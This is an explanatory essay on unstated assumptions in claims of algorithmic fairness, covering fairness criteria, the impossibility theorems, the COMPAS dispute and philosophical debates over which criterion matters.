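# Unstated assumptions in claims that machine learning systems are fair, and how they decide the choice of fairness criterion

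## Fairness claims, fairness criteria and why the criteria conflict

Machine learning systems are computer programs that find patterns in records of past cases and use them to make predictions about new ones. Lenders use these systems to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts use them to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and employers and universities use them to sort applications. Because the predictions affect what happens to people, researchers have developed a field called algorithmic fairness, which studies when such systems treat different groups fairly.

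Much of that research proposes fairness criteria. A fairness criterion is a formal condition, usually an equality between groups, that a system must meet to count as fair. Researchers have proposed dozens. Several of the best known cannot all be met at once except in unusual circumstances, so a system that meets one will normally fail another. As a result, people who agree on every measurement of a system can still disagree about whether it is fair.

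### Fairness claims and their premises

A fairness claim is a statement that a system is fair or unfair, together with the reasons offered for it. Suppose a lender calls its model fair because it approves 80% of the men who would repay and 80% of the women who would. Someone could accept those figures and still reject the conclusion, because it also depends on assumptions the lender may never have stated: that its repayment records are sound, that applicants who would repay are the group in which men and women must fare equally well, and that nothing else about the model is objectionable.

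An assumption here is a premise that a fairness claim needs in order to follow from its evidence. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, take the idea from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in everyday language. An assumption supports a conclusion or fills a gap in the reasoning that leads to it. If the assumption is false, the conclusion loses support, though it may still be true for some other reason. The person making the argument may not have stated the assumption or even noticed it. For example, a developer can leave certain texts out of a model's training data without comment, and a colleague can later work out what the developer must have assumed. Choosing a performance measure is also an argument that can rest on unstated assumptions.

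The premise that matters most here is the one that justifies the step from evidence to conclusion, which theorists of argument call the warrant. The lender's warrant would be something like "a lending model is fair if, in every group, it approves the same share of the applicants who would repay". Stating the warrant this plainly invites objections, which may be one reason people seldom state it.

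Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argued in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that the many quantitative measures of fairness proposed in the research literature "rest on unstated assumptions about fairness in society", and that these assumptions often contradict one another once someone spells them out. They proposed separating beliefs from mechanisms, the procedures that make sense if the beliefs are true. The main beliefs they considered were "what you see is what you get" (the records reflect people's real qualities) and "we're all equal" (the groups do not really differ in those qualities).

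### The criteria

Stating the criteria exactly requires some notation. G is the sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, that defines the groups, and a and b are two of those groups. X is everything else on record about a person. Y is the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict; in lending, Y = 1 if the person repays and 0 if not. The model may produce a score S, an estimate of the chance that Y = 1. D is the decision, with D = 1 if it is favourable. P(D = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that receives the favourable decision; the condition after the bar limits which people are counted. The base rate of group a is P(Y = 1 | G = a), the share of the group with Y = 1.

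Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires every group to receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups and ignores the outcome Y, such as whether an applicant repays a loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could therefore satisfy the criterion by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. They also object that when repayment rates differ between groups, the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor, which would approve exactly the people who repay.

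They proposed equalized odds instead. It requires every group to have the same true positive rate (the share of repayers who get approval) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get approval):

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

Equal opportunity keeps only one part of equalized odds, the requirement that true positive rates be equal across groups. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but the criterion places no requirement on how people who would default are treated. A perfect predictor satisfies both equalized odds and equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues consider an advantage of the two criteria.

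Predictive parity swaps the decision and the outcome. Among the people who receive the favourable decision, every group must have the same share of good outcomes:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

That share goes by the name of positive predictive value. Calibration within groups is a close relative that applies to scores. In every group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 must have the outcome, and likewise for every other score:

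P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Researchers in educational testing were arguing over versions of these ideas in the 1960s. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the textbook chapter *Classification* that ordinary training tends to produce approximately calibrated scores without any effort at fairness, provided the model can detect group membership from the data. So a vendor who reports calibration may be showing little more than that the model was built competently.

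Individual fairness makes no comparison of group rates. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that people who are similar for the purpose of the decision be treated similarly. Formally, there is a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are with respect to the task, running from 0 to 1, and the system assigns each person a probability of each decision. The condition is

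distance between the probabilities for x and y ≤ d(x, y)

If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart under d, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. What counts as fair therefore depends on d. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying d is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply it. They also prove that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only if the two groups, taken as wholes, are close together under d.

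Finally, a developer can simply leave out the sensitive attribute, a policy known as fairness through unawareness. The decision may depend on X and not on G, so two people with the same X get the same decision:

D(x, a) = D(x, b), for every x

Leaving out the sensitive attribute is the easiest condition to meet and among the weakest, because other entries in the record usually carry the same information. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such clue reveals little about a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can identify it with high accuracy. Leaving the attribute out can also do harm, for instance where the right medication differs by race because race correlates with an underlying cause.

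### A loan example

Suppose a lender gives every applicant a loan in a trial, so that it learns every outcome. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and 60 repay in A and 40 in B. The lender then finds that a model would have approved 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Repay | 60 | 40 |
| Repayers the model would approve | 48 | 32 |
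| Defaulters the model would approve | 8 | 12 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 44% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Share of refused applicants who repay | 27.3% | 14.3% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, and so does equal opportunity. Demographic parity fails, since the approval rates are 56% and 44%. Predictive parity also fails, by 13 percentage points.

Three people could now make different fairness claims without getting any of the numbers wrong. The lender could call the model fair because repayers have the same chance of approval in both groups, as do defaulters. An applicant from B could call it unfair because B gets fewer loans. An applicant from A could also call it unfair, because the people approved from B are more likely to default, and conclude that B must be held to a lower standard.

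If the lender changes only its approvals in B, it cannot achieve predictive parity or demographic parity without losing equalized odds. Predictive parity requires B to match A's ratio of six approved repayers for every approved defaulter. If the model still approved 12 defaulters in B, it would need to approve 72 repayers there, and B has only 40. If it still approved 32 repayers in B, it could approve only about five defaulters, which is 9% of B's defaulters against 20% of A's. Demographic parity requires raising B's approvals from 44 to 56, but only 8 of the 12 additional people could be repayers. Even if the lender identified all 8, it would be approving all of B's repayers against 80% of A's.

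Similar conflicts appear in real lending data. *Classification* reports an exercise with 2003 credit scores and repayment records for 174,047 people in the United States, assuming that a default costs a lender six times what a repaid loan earns. When the lender chose thresholds to maximize profit, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers was twice that for Black borrowers. When it had to accept every group at the same rate, the false positive rate for Black borrowers was more than three times that for Asian borrowers. Equalized odds removed both gaps, but it reduced profit somewhat and required different score thresholds for different groups. A lender that is unaware of group membership cannot set such thresholds, so unawareness, the simplest criterion on the list, makes the others harder to satisfy.

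The same cost ratio shows why a lender might care about predictive parity. If a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns, the lender in the loan example would break even on group A (48 repaid loans and 8 defaults) and lose heavily on group B.

### Why the criteria conflict

The loan example is no accident of the numbers. Take any group in which a share p repays, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The good approvals, as a share of the group, are TPR × p. The bad approvals are FPR × (1 − p). The positive predictive value, PPV, is the good approvals divided by all approvals, so the ratio of good to bad approvals is PPV / (1 − PPV), and therefore

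PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

The odds that an approved applicant repays equal the group's overall odds of repayment multiplied by a factor that depends only on the error rates. In the example, that factor is 80/20, or 4, in both groups. Group A's overall odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the odds for its approved applicants are 6, a repayment rate of 85.7%. Group B's overall odds are 40 to 60, so the odds for its approved applicants are 2.67, a repayment rate of 72.7%. When the factor is the same but the overall odds differ, the odds for approved applicants must differ too.

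Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity in a rearranged form, with the false negative rate FNR standing for 1 − TPR:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation gives her result that if predictive parity holds and the base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups. All three measures can be equal if the base rates are equal. They can also be equal if the system makes no false positives, because the right-hand side is then zero whatever the value of p. Perfect prediction meets this second condition, but so does a very cautious lender. A lender that approved half the repayers and no defaulters in each group would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. Any unfairness would then be among the people it refused, of whom 43% in A and 25% in B would have repaid. Making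 the predictive values for refusals equal too would require perfect prediction, leaving aside the absurd case of a system that is wrong about everybody.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's approval rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is its base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates, which is 0.6 × 20 = 12 percentage points in the example. The approval rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which would make it useless for predicting repayment.

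Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding theorem for scores. Its first condition is calibration within groups. The other two extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. The average score must be the same across groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

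The core of the proof fits in a few lines. Under calibration, the scores of all the people in a group add up to the number of them who repay. (Ten people with a score of 0.7 have scores adding up to 7, and 7 of them repay.) Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers, the same in both groups as the other conditions demand. For the loan example this gives

Group A: 40x + 60y = 60

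Group B: 60x + 40y = 40

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Every defaulter gets a score of zero and every repayer a score of one, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions, including the unhelpful one of giving everybody the same score. The group also proved an approximate version, in which a system that comes close to meeting all three conditions must be close to either perfect prediction or equal base rates. The argument applies equally to scores assigned by a human loan officer.

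Whether criteria conflict can depend on whether each applies to scores or to decisions. Suppose the model in the loan example reports its estimates as scores. Approved applicants score 0.857 in A and 0.727 in B, and refused applicants score 0.273 in A and 0.143 in B. These scores are calibrated within groups by construction. Approving everyone above 0.5 reproduces the original decisions, which satisfy equalized odds, so calibrated scores can coexist with equal error rates in the decisions. However, average scores are unequal (0.74 for repayers in A, 0.61 in B), and predictive parity still fails. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 the conditions under which such scores exist. The 2026 paper adds another way to avoid the conflict. Chouldechova's theorem takes behaviour as given, but people may respond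 to the rule a lender or court will use to judge them, and the paper constructs rules under which error rates and predictive values are both equal once people have responded. Whether borrowers or defendants respond as the model requires is an empirical question.

Other recent work has mostly extended the original results. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) covers every finite checklist of criteria, not only particular pairs and triples. It shows that when base rates differ, removing group information from a model's features both overall and within each outcome class removes all their predictive value. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) is more encouraging. For predictors calibrated over the whole population, it treats violations of the criteria as shares of a total that shrinks as accuracy improves. Greater accuracy also narrows the gap in the loan example. If the model approved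 95% of repayers and 5% of defaulters in each group, 96.6% of approved applicants in one group and 92.7% in the other would repay, a gap of four points instead of thirteen. Better prediction therefore reduces what is lost by choosing one criterion over another, but it doesn't determine which one to choose.

### The COMPAS dispute

Most of these theorems grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that gives criminal defendants risk scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains ProPublica's method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and kept those scored before trial. They matched these people to court records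 by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

Unlike in the loan example, a "positive" here is the unfavourable label. A false positive is therefore a person whom the tool rated as higher risk but who was not arrested again, and the predictive value is calculated among the people rated as higher risk.

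| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest: low / higher risk label | 990 / 805 | 1,139 / 349 |
| New arrest: low / higher risk label | 532 / 1,369 | 461 / 505 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| New arrest among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its conclusion on error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labeled higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have been labeled low risk.

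Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, reanalyzed ProPublica's data and rejected its conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* appeals to what it calls accuracy equity and predictive parity. ProPublica's own count largely supports the claim of predictive parity, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a higher-risk label were arrested again. On accuracy, Northpointe's validation study had measured how often the tool ranks a person who reoffends above one who does not, and had found 69% for white and 67% for Black defendants. ProPublica's figures for the same measure were lower but also nearly equal, at 62.5% and 62.3%. Other critics of the story added that the scores were well calibrated.

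Part of the argument was about data handling. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had included people its reporters had followed for less than two years. The *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that ProPublica had included them only in an analysis that takes time into account. Some critics also thought the cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates remained at a cut-off of 7. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important mistake in how ProPublica had put together its two-year data sets. The exact percentages, including the base rates, therefore deserve some caution.

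Whatever the exact percentages, if the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, the identity implies that the groups must differ in their false positive rate, their false negative rate, or the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend. Suppose COMPAS had made errors at the same rate for both groups, say at the overall rates in ProPublica's data (32% false positives and 37% false negatives). Then about 67% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk would have reoffended, against 56% of the white defendants. This would have resolved ProPublica's complaint but removed Northpointe's defence. The higher-risk label would have understated the danger from Black defendants relative to white defendants, which would surely have drawn criticism too.

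*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes the debate that followed as one in which people either tried to reconcile the two definitions or insisted that one of them was correct. The theorems ended the attempts at full reconciliation but did not resolve the disagreement over which definition was correct.

### Having to choose

The theorems show that if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, at least one of the criteria fails. Anyone who builds or approves such a system therefore chooses which one, whether or not they notice. The theorems don't settle which criterion to give up, since dropping either calibration or equal error rates resolves the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation about how to handle it, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. One can also deny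 that fairness requires any of these criteria, in which case the theorems matter much less.

The reasons for choosing a criterion therefore have to come from elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the criteria reflect different people's points of view. Equalized odds groups people by what they go on to do, as a defendant who will not reoffend would want. Predictive parity groups people by the decision, which is all the judge or lender knows at the time. Someone who distrusts the recorded outcomes, perhaps because the police arrest one group more readily than the other for the same conduct, has little reason to care about either criterion, since both rely on Y. That person may prefer demographic parity, which does not use Y.

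The choice also depends on what the decision does to people. Chouldechova imagines a sentencing rule under which defendants labelled high risk get a long penalty and the rest get a short one. Among people who will not reoffend, the group with the higher false positive rate then gets a longer penalty on average. The difference is the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a year between the two penalties, Black defendants who would not reoffend get about two and a half months more. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and in those courts a high score may be closer to a benefit. The same gap in false positive rates would then mean that Black defendants who did not need the help were more likely to be offered it.

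## Does meeting a criterion show that a system is fair?

Suppose the lender in the loan example chooses equalized odds for good reasons and reports that its model meets the criterion. Whether that makes the model fair depends on how equalized odds relates to fairness.

### Four readings of a criterion

Meeting a criterion shows that a system is fair only if the criterion is a sufficient condition for fairness, and even then a system that fails it may be fair too. If the criterion is only a necessary condition, any system that fails it is unfair, but one that meets it may be unfair for some other reason. Researchers who call a criterion a "definition" of fairness imply that it is both necessary and sufficient. On a weaker reading, the result is evidence that makes fairness more or less likely but does not prove or disprove it. A developer can also use a criterion as a constraint on training,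 to find the most accurate model among those that meet it. A constraint is an instruction rather than a claim about fairness, but a developer who imposes one to make a model fair is assuming that meeting the criterion is sufficient, or nearly so.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, observes that practitioners treat a criterion as necessary for fairness when they audit a system and as sufficient when they repair one. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica inferred bias from unequal error rates, which works only if equal error rates are necessary for fairness. Northpointe inferred the absence of bias from predictive parity, which works only if predictive parity is sufficient. According to *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022), training a system to meet a criterion also assumes an exception to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

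### Why meeting a criterion is not enough

A system can meet a fairness criterion and still be unfair. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan imagine a graduate program that requires an entrance exam and holds it only on a minority's religious holiday. A few members of the minority take the exam anyway, and it identifies the qualified candidates perfectly in both groups. Equalized odds holds among those who took the exam, but the program is unfair because most of the minority never had a chance to apply.

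An unfair system can meet other criteria too. Fleisher describes a college that selects white applicants accurately and Black applicants at random, but meets demographic parity because it selects both groups at the same rate. In another case, from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, a bank scores mortgage applicants only by zip code because it wants to turn away Black applicants, who live mostly in poorer areas. If Black and white residents of each zip code default at similar rates, the score is calibrated for both races.

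Castro and colleagues also discuss counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different demographic group. A bank might decide whose business loans to insure by predicting applicants' future business decisions. Frank has a history of foolhardy decisions but won't make another one soon. Rita has always been responsible but will soon make one mistake. The bank predicts both correctly, insures Frank and refuses Rita. These decisions satisfy counterfactual fairness if group membership has no influence on the predictions. But luck egalitarians think it unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own, and they can object that Rita has not yet made the choice that counts against her.

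An outcome can also fail a criterion when a luck egalitarian would accept it, as in the case of the scarce drug. A hospital has two doses for two patients, Alice and Bob, and an algorithm picks the distribution with the greatest total health benefit. This happens to be one dose each, which restores both patients to the same level of health, so a luck egalitarian has no objection. Counterfactual fairness can still fail, because the algorithm might have given Bob both doses if Alice had belonged to a group that responds less well to the drug.

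These counterexamples have premises of their own. Someone who rejects luck egalitarianism may see nothing wrong with Rita's refusal. In another of the poster's cases, an employer uses an accurate but imperfect test, and members of a minority are more often qualified because other employers discriminate against them. According to the poster, equalized odds fails because true positives are more common in the minority. But a group with more qualified people will have more true positives even if the test recognizes qualified people equally well in both groups, so the true positive rates could still be equal.

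### Longer checklists

*The Pokémon Theorem*, published in May 2026, proves that no finite list of fairness criteria, however long, can rule out a difference between the groups that a further criterion would detect.

Suppose everyone in group A earns $50,000, while half of group B earns $40,000 and the other half earns $60,000. A checklist that compares only average incomes would show no difference between the groups. A second check, on the share of people earning more than $55,000, would show 0% in A and 50% in B.

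In the theorem, a criterion is a function c of a person's recorded features X, and it holds if c has the same average in both groups:

E[c(X) | G = a] = E[c(X) | G = b]

For demographic parity, c(X) is 1 if the model approves someone with features X and 0 if not. The proof represents the whole difference between the two groups' data as a vector, δ, and each criterion as a direction, v. The gap a criterion measures is the dot product of v and δ, so the criterion holds if v is at right angles to δ. As long as the groups' data differ, δ has some length, so a new criterion pointing along δ will show a gap even if the entire checklist holds.

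The theorem requires a representation of the data in which different distributions always get different vectors. Unlike the impossibility results, it does not require unequal base rates. Versions of it cover error rates and calibration. Allowing a tolerance doesn't remove the problem. If m criteria, at right angles to one another and of unit length, each hold to within ε, some further criterion still fails whenever δ is longer than √m × ε.

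The theorem does not apply when the records can take only d different values, because d − 1 well-chosen criteria are then enough to establish that the groups' data are identical. It also does not cover individual fairness or causal criteria. The larger limitation is that a failed criterion need not indicate anything unfair. The extra criterion might pick up a difference in the share of surnames beginning with M, and the paper accepts that whether a difference matters depends on the application. The theorem is therefore a problem for the view that fairness requires the groups' data to be identical, which few people hold.

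The paper's result on approximate fairness is more useful to a lender. For a yes-or-no decision, let the signal be TPR − FPR, which measures how well the model separates repayers from defaulters. Let ε now be the gap in approval rates, and let ρ be the gap in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger. Then in each group

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |difference in base rates|

The model in the loan example, with a signal of 0.6, is already at this limit, so the lender must halve the signal if it wants to halve the gap in approvals and keep equalized odds. It could do this by refusing a random half of all applicants. Approval rates would then fall to 28% and 22%, and the lender would turn away 40 of the 80 repayers it would otherwise have approved.

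A short list of criteria can still achieve a good deal. On the COMPAS data, meeting the two best criteria left a difference too small to measure. However, those two were directions computed from the data, and nobody had proposed them as criteria on moral grounds.

### Coins and rooms

To refute the claim that a system must meet a criterion to be fair, we need an example of a system that fails the criterion but is clearly fair. Systems that predict human behaviour are rarely clearly fair, so Hedden (2021) uses an example with coins in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*.

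Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor reads the label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair predictor can fail it.
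2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
3. The coin predictor can fail every standard statistical criterion except calibration within groups.
4. Therefore none of the other criteria is necessary for fairness.

Premise 3 follows from arithmetic. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, each room has 10 heads among its 20 people. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results cannot explain what follows.

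| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
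| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row corresponds to a criterion that requires the two rooms to match, and all ten fail, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Calibration holds, because a label of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room. The other figures differ because room A has clearer cases, with labels further from 0.5, so the predictor makes fewer mistakes there. Error rates depend on how many hard cases a group contains, even when the predictor treats every case alike.

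Premise 2 is the argument's moral claim. Hedden asks whether the predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group. The predictor ignores the room, the label is not a stand-in for the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Even if prizes and penalties depended on the predictions, the people in room B would have no complaint about being in room B. This answers the possible objection that predictions about coins can't be unfair because nothing depends on them. If the predictor is perfectly fair, failing these criteria is not even a partial unfairness that some other merit outweighs.

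This conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because a fair predictor can still feed into unfair decisions or make an existing injustice worse. The best remedy may then be to change the decision rule or social policy. Hedden also grants that race, unlike a room, is tied to a history of oppression and influences the features used in a prediction.

The coin case doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it doesn't prove that calibration is necessary either. The argument for requiring it is that a score with different meanings in different groups seems to treat people differently because of their group. Fleisher offers a counterexample. A city must decide which houses to clear of lead paint, and because a missed house could poison a child, its system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 means a higher risk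 for them, yet nobody has been treated unfairly. A defender of calibration could answer that the 10 is a decision to treat every house, not an estimate of risk. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias, and asks why algorithms should be different. Another difficulty is that everyone belongs to many groups, so a score can be calibrated for each race and for each sex and still mean something different for Black women.

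### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that the coin predictor is fair but deny that the result carries over to most machine learning. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin many times, but a court can't release the same defendant many times, so a tool such as COMPAS has to learn from other defendants. They compare fairness criteria to blueness in whales. If one kind of whale can be healthy without being blue, blueness is not necessary for the health of whales in general, but it may still be necessary for the health of another kind.

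To show that the difference matters morally, Viganò and colleagues appeal to a principle that people should be treated as individuals. A car insurer could base a driver's premium on that driver's own record or on the accidents of other people of the same age. The second method makes the driver pay for what strangers did. Viganò and colleagues regard this as wrong unless something justifies it, usually a benefit to people overall. They suggest that the benefit may justify the method only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, and that a criterion such as equalized odds might make it proportionate.

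This reply shows at most that a criterion could be necessary for predictions that use other people's data, not that any criterion is. Fleisher responds by changing the example so that a factory makes the coins in batches, the coins in each batch share the same bias, and each coin's label comes from tossing other coins in its batch. The numbers stay the same and nothing becomes unfair. Viganò's group could reasonably answer that coins have no claim to be treated as individuals.

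Hedden's paper contains a better response, a second version of the case without coins. A lender uses any calibrated predictor of loan default, perhaps one trained on thousands of other borrowers, and assigns the applicants at random to two rooms. Depending on who ends up in which room, the predictor can fail the same criteria. (Large random groups would usually have similar results, but the argument needs only one exception.) It is hard to see why fairness would require the lender to equalize error rates between two rooms that have no significance to anyone. Someone who thinks fairness does require this between races must be relying on a premise about race, such as its history or its effect on people's records, and the source of the training data doesn't supply that premise.

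### The dispute over false positives

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates, one of the measures behind ProPublica's charge. In Long's example, a teacher grades papers from two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in Section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so a B is the right grade 80% of the time in both sections. But of the papers that deserved an A, 10% got a B in Section 1 (2 of 20), against 40% in Section 2 (4 of 10).

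Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that being in his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher applies the same standard in both sections and a B is equally likely to be wrong in either. If an inequality gives the members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to the other group, they have no complaint of unfairness based on it. If none of them has such a complaint, the inequality does not show that the procedure is unfair to the group.

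The argument is weakest in its claim about what Filbert should prefer. He knows that he deserved an A, and students who deserved an A did much worse in Section 2 than in Section 1. But moving to Section 1 would help him only if the teacher would have graded his paper differently there, and by assumption the teacher would not. This reply is less convincing when group membership affects the record itself. A Black defendant may reasonably think that if he were white, the police would have stopped him less often and he would have fewer arrests. That gives him a reason to wish he belonged to the other group, but the reason is the policing, not the false positive rate.

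Long suggests that equal false positive rates seem fair because people are thinking of a different situation. If 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip and there is room for only 120, an equal lottery gives each of them the same chance of missing out, whatever their sex. A judge, by contrast, doesn't know which defendants are harmless.

What a judge can control is the threshold for detention. Suppose detaining someone needlessly does harm c, and releasing someone who then reoffends does harm r. If p is the chance of reoffending, detention does less expected harm when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

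p > c / (c + r)

If needless detention is four times as bad as a mistaken release, the risk threshold for detention is 0.8. A higher threshold for one group can be justified if detention harms that group more. But with a calibrated score, equalizing false positive rates generally requires different thresholds just because the groups' base rates differ. Suppose the court used the same score to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, and some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk were paid.

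Long thinks calibration does matter to fairness. If a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for Black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with an 8 would unknowingly apply a harsher standard to Black defendants.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes nearly the opposite view of calibration and predictive parity, arguing that they concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. She gives more weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In her invented example, a positive result on a disease test is about equally reliable for two groups, since 75% of Greens and 76% of Blues who test positive are sick. But the test wrongly flags 59% of healthy Greens and only 8% of healthy Blues, and misses 9% of sick Greens and 58% of sick Blues. The ratio of the two error rates is about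 6.5 for Greens and 0.14 for Blues. If the same figures described a parole tool, its mistakes would mostly keep Greens in prison and let Blues out.

Hellman says this disparity gives reason to suspect unfairness, because the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. She does not say the disparity is itself unfair, so the coin case doesn't refute her, even though the ratio there is 3 in one room and 1 in the other. Long also accepts that unequal false positive rates are often a symptom of underlying unfairness and a reason to look more closely. They disagree more sharply about calibration, and that disagreement depends on what decision makers know. A judge who knows that a score is miscalibrated can correct for it, but one who doesn't will treat people unequally because of a false belief.

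### Criteria as evidence

If unequal error rates are only a reason to suspect unfairness, we still need to know how strong a reason they are. Fleisher extends this evidential reading to all the criteria. Failing a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, even though a fair system can fail it and an unfair system can meet it. Similarly, fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence against a suspect, even though an innocent owner can leave prints and a murderer can wear gloves.

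To use a criterion in this way, an auditor first works out what results a fair system would produce, given the moral principles that apply and what is known about the setting. The actual results are evidence of unfairness to the extent that they differ from those expected results. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is unfair. If 90% of unfair systems and 10% of fair ones would show a certain gap, finding the gap raises that probability to 90%. If 80% of fair systems, rather than 10%, would show the gap, the probability rises only to 53%.

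Background knowledge can therefore make a result much weaker evidence about whether a system is fair. Suppose a credit score is meant to help consumers judge whether they can afford a loan. The score should mean the same thing for every group, so a failure of calibration would be worrying. But if the groups repay at different rates, a well-calibrated score will normally have unequal false positive rates, so finding them is little evidence that the score is unfair.

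Fleisher nevertheless thinks that the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates may outweigh the evidence from calibration, because the gap shows who is harmed by needless detention. This is hard to reconcile with the credit example, since we would also expect a calibrated COMPAS to show a gap. The two judgments are compatible if one concerns the scoring tool and the other concerns the criminal justice system. The gap adds little to what the base rates already show about the tool, but it may reveal a good deal about the system that produced those base rates and now acts on the scores.

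On this view, anyone who reports a metric should also state whether they are judging the model or the whole institution that uses it. They should give the base rates, explain what result they would have expected from a fair system and why, and mention any innocent explanation for the actual result. They must also disclose if the developer trained the model to meet the criterion, because the result may then reflect only the training target. Fleisher compares such training to managing the news. For example, raising white defendants' scores could equalize COMPAS's false positive rates, but COMPAS would wrongly label Black defendants as high risk as often as before.

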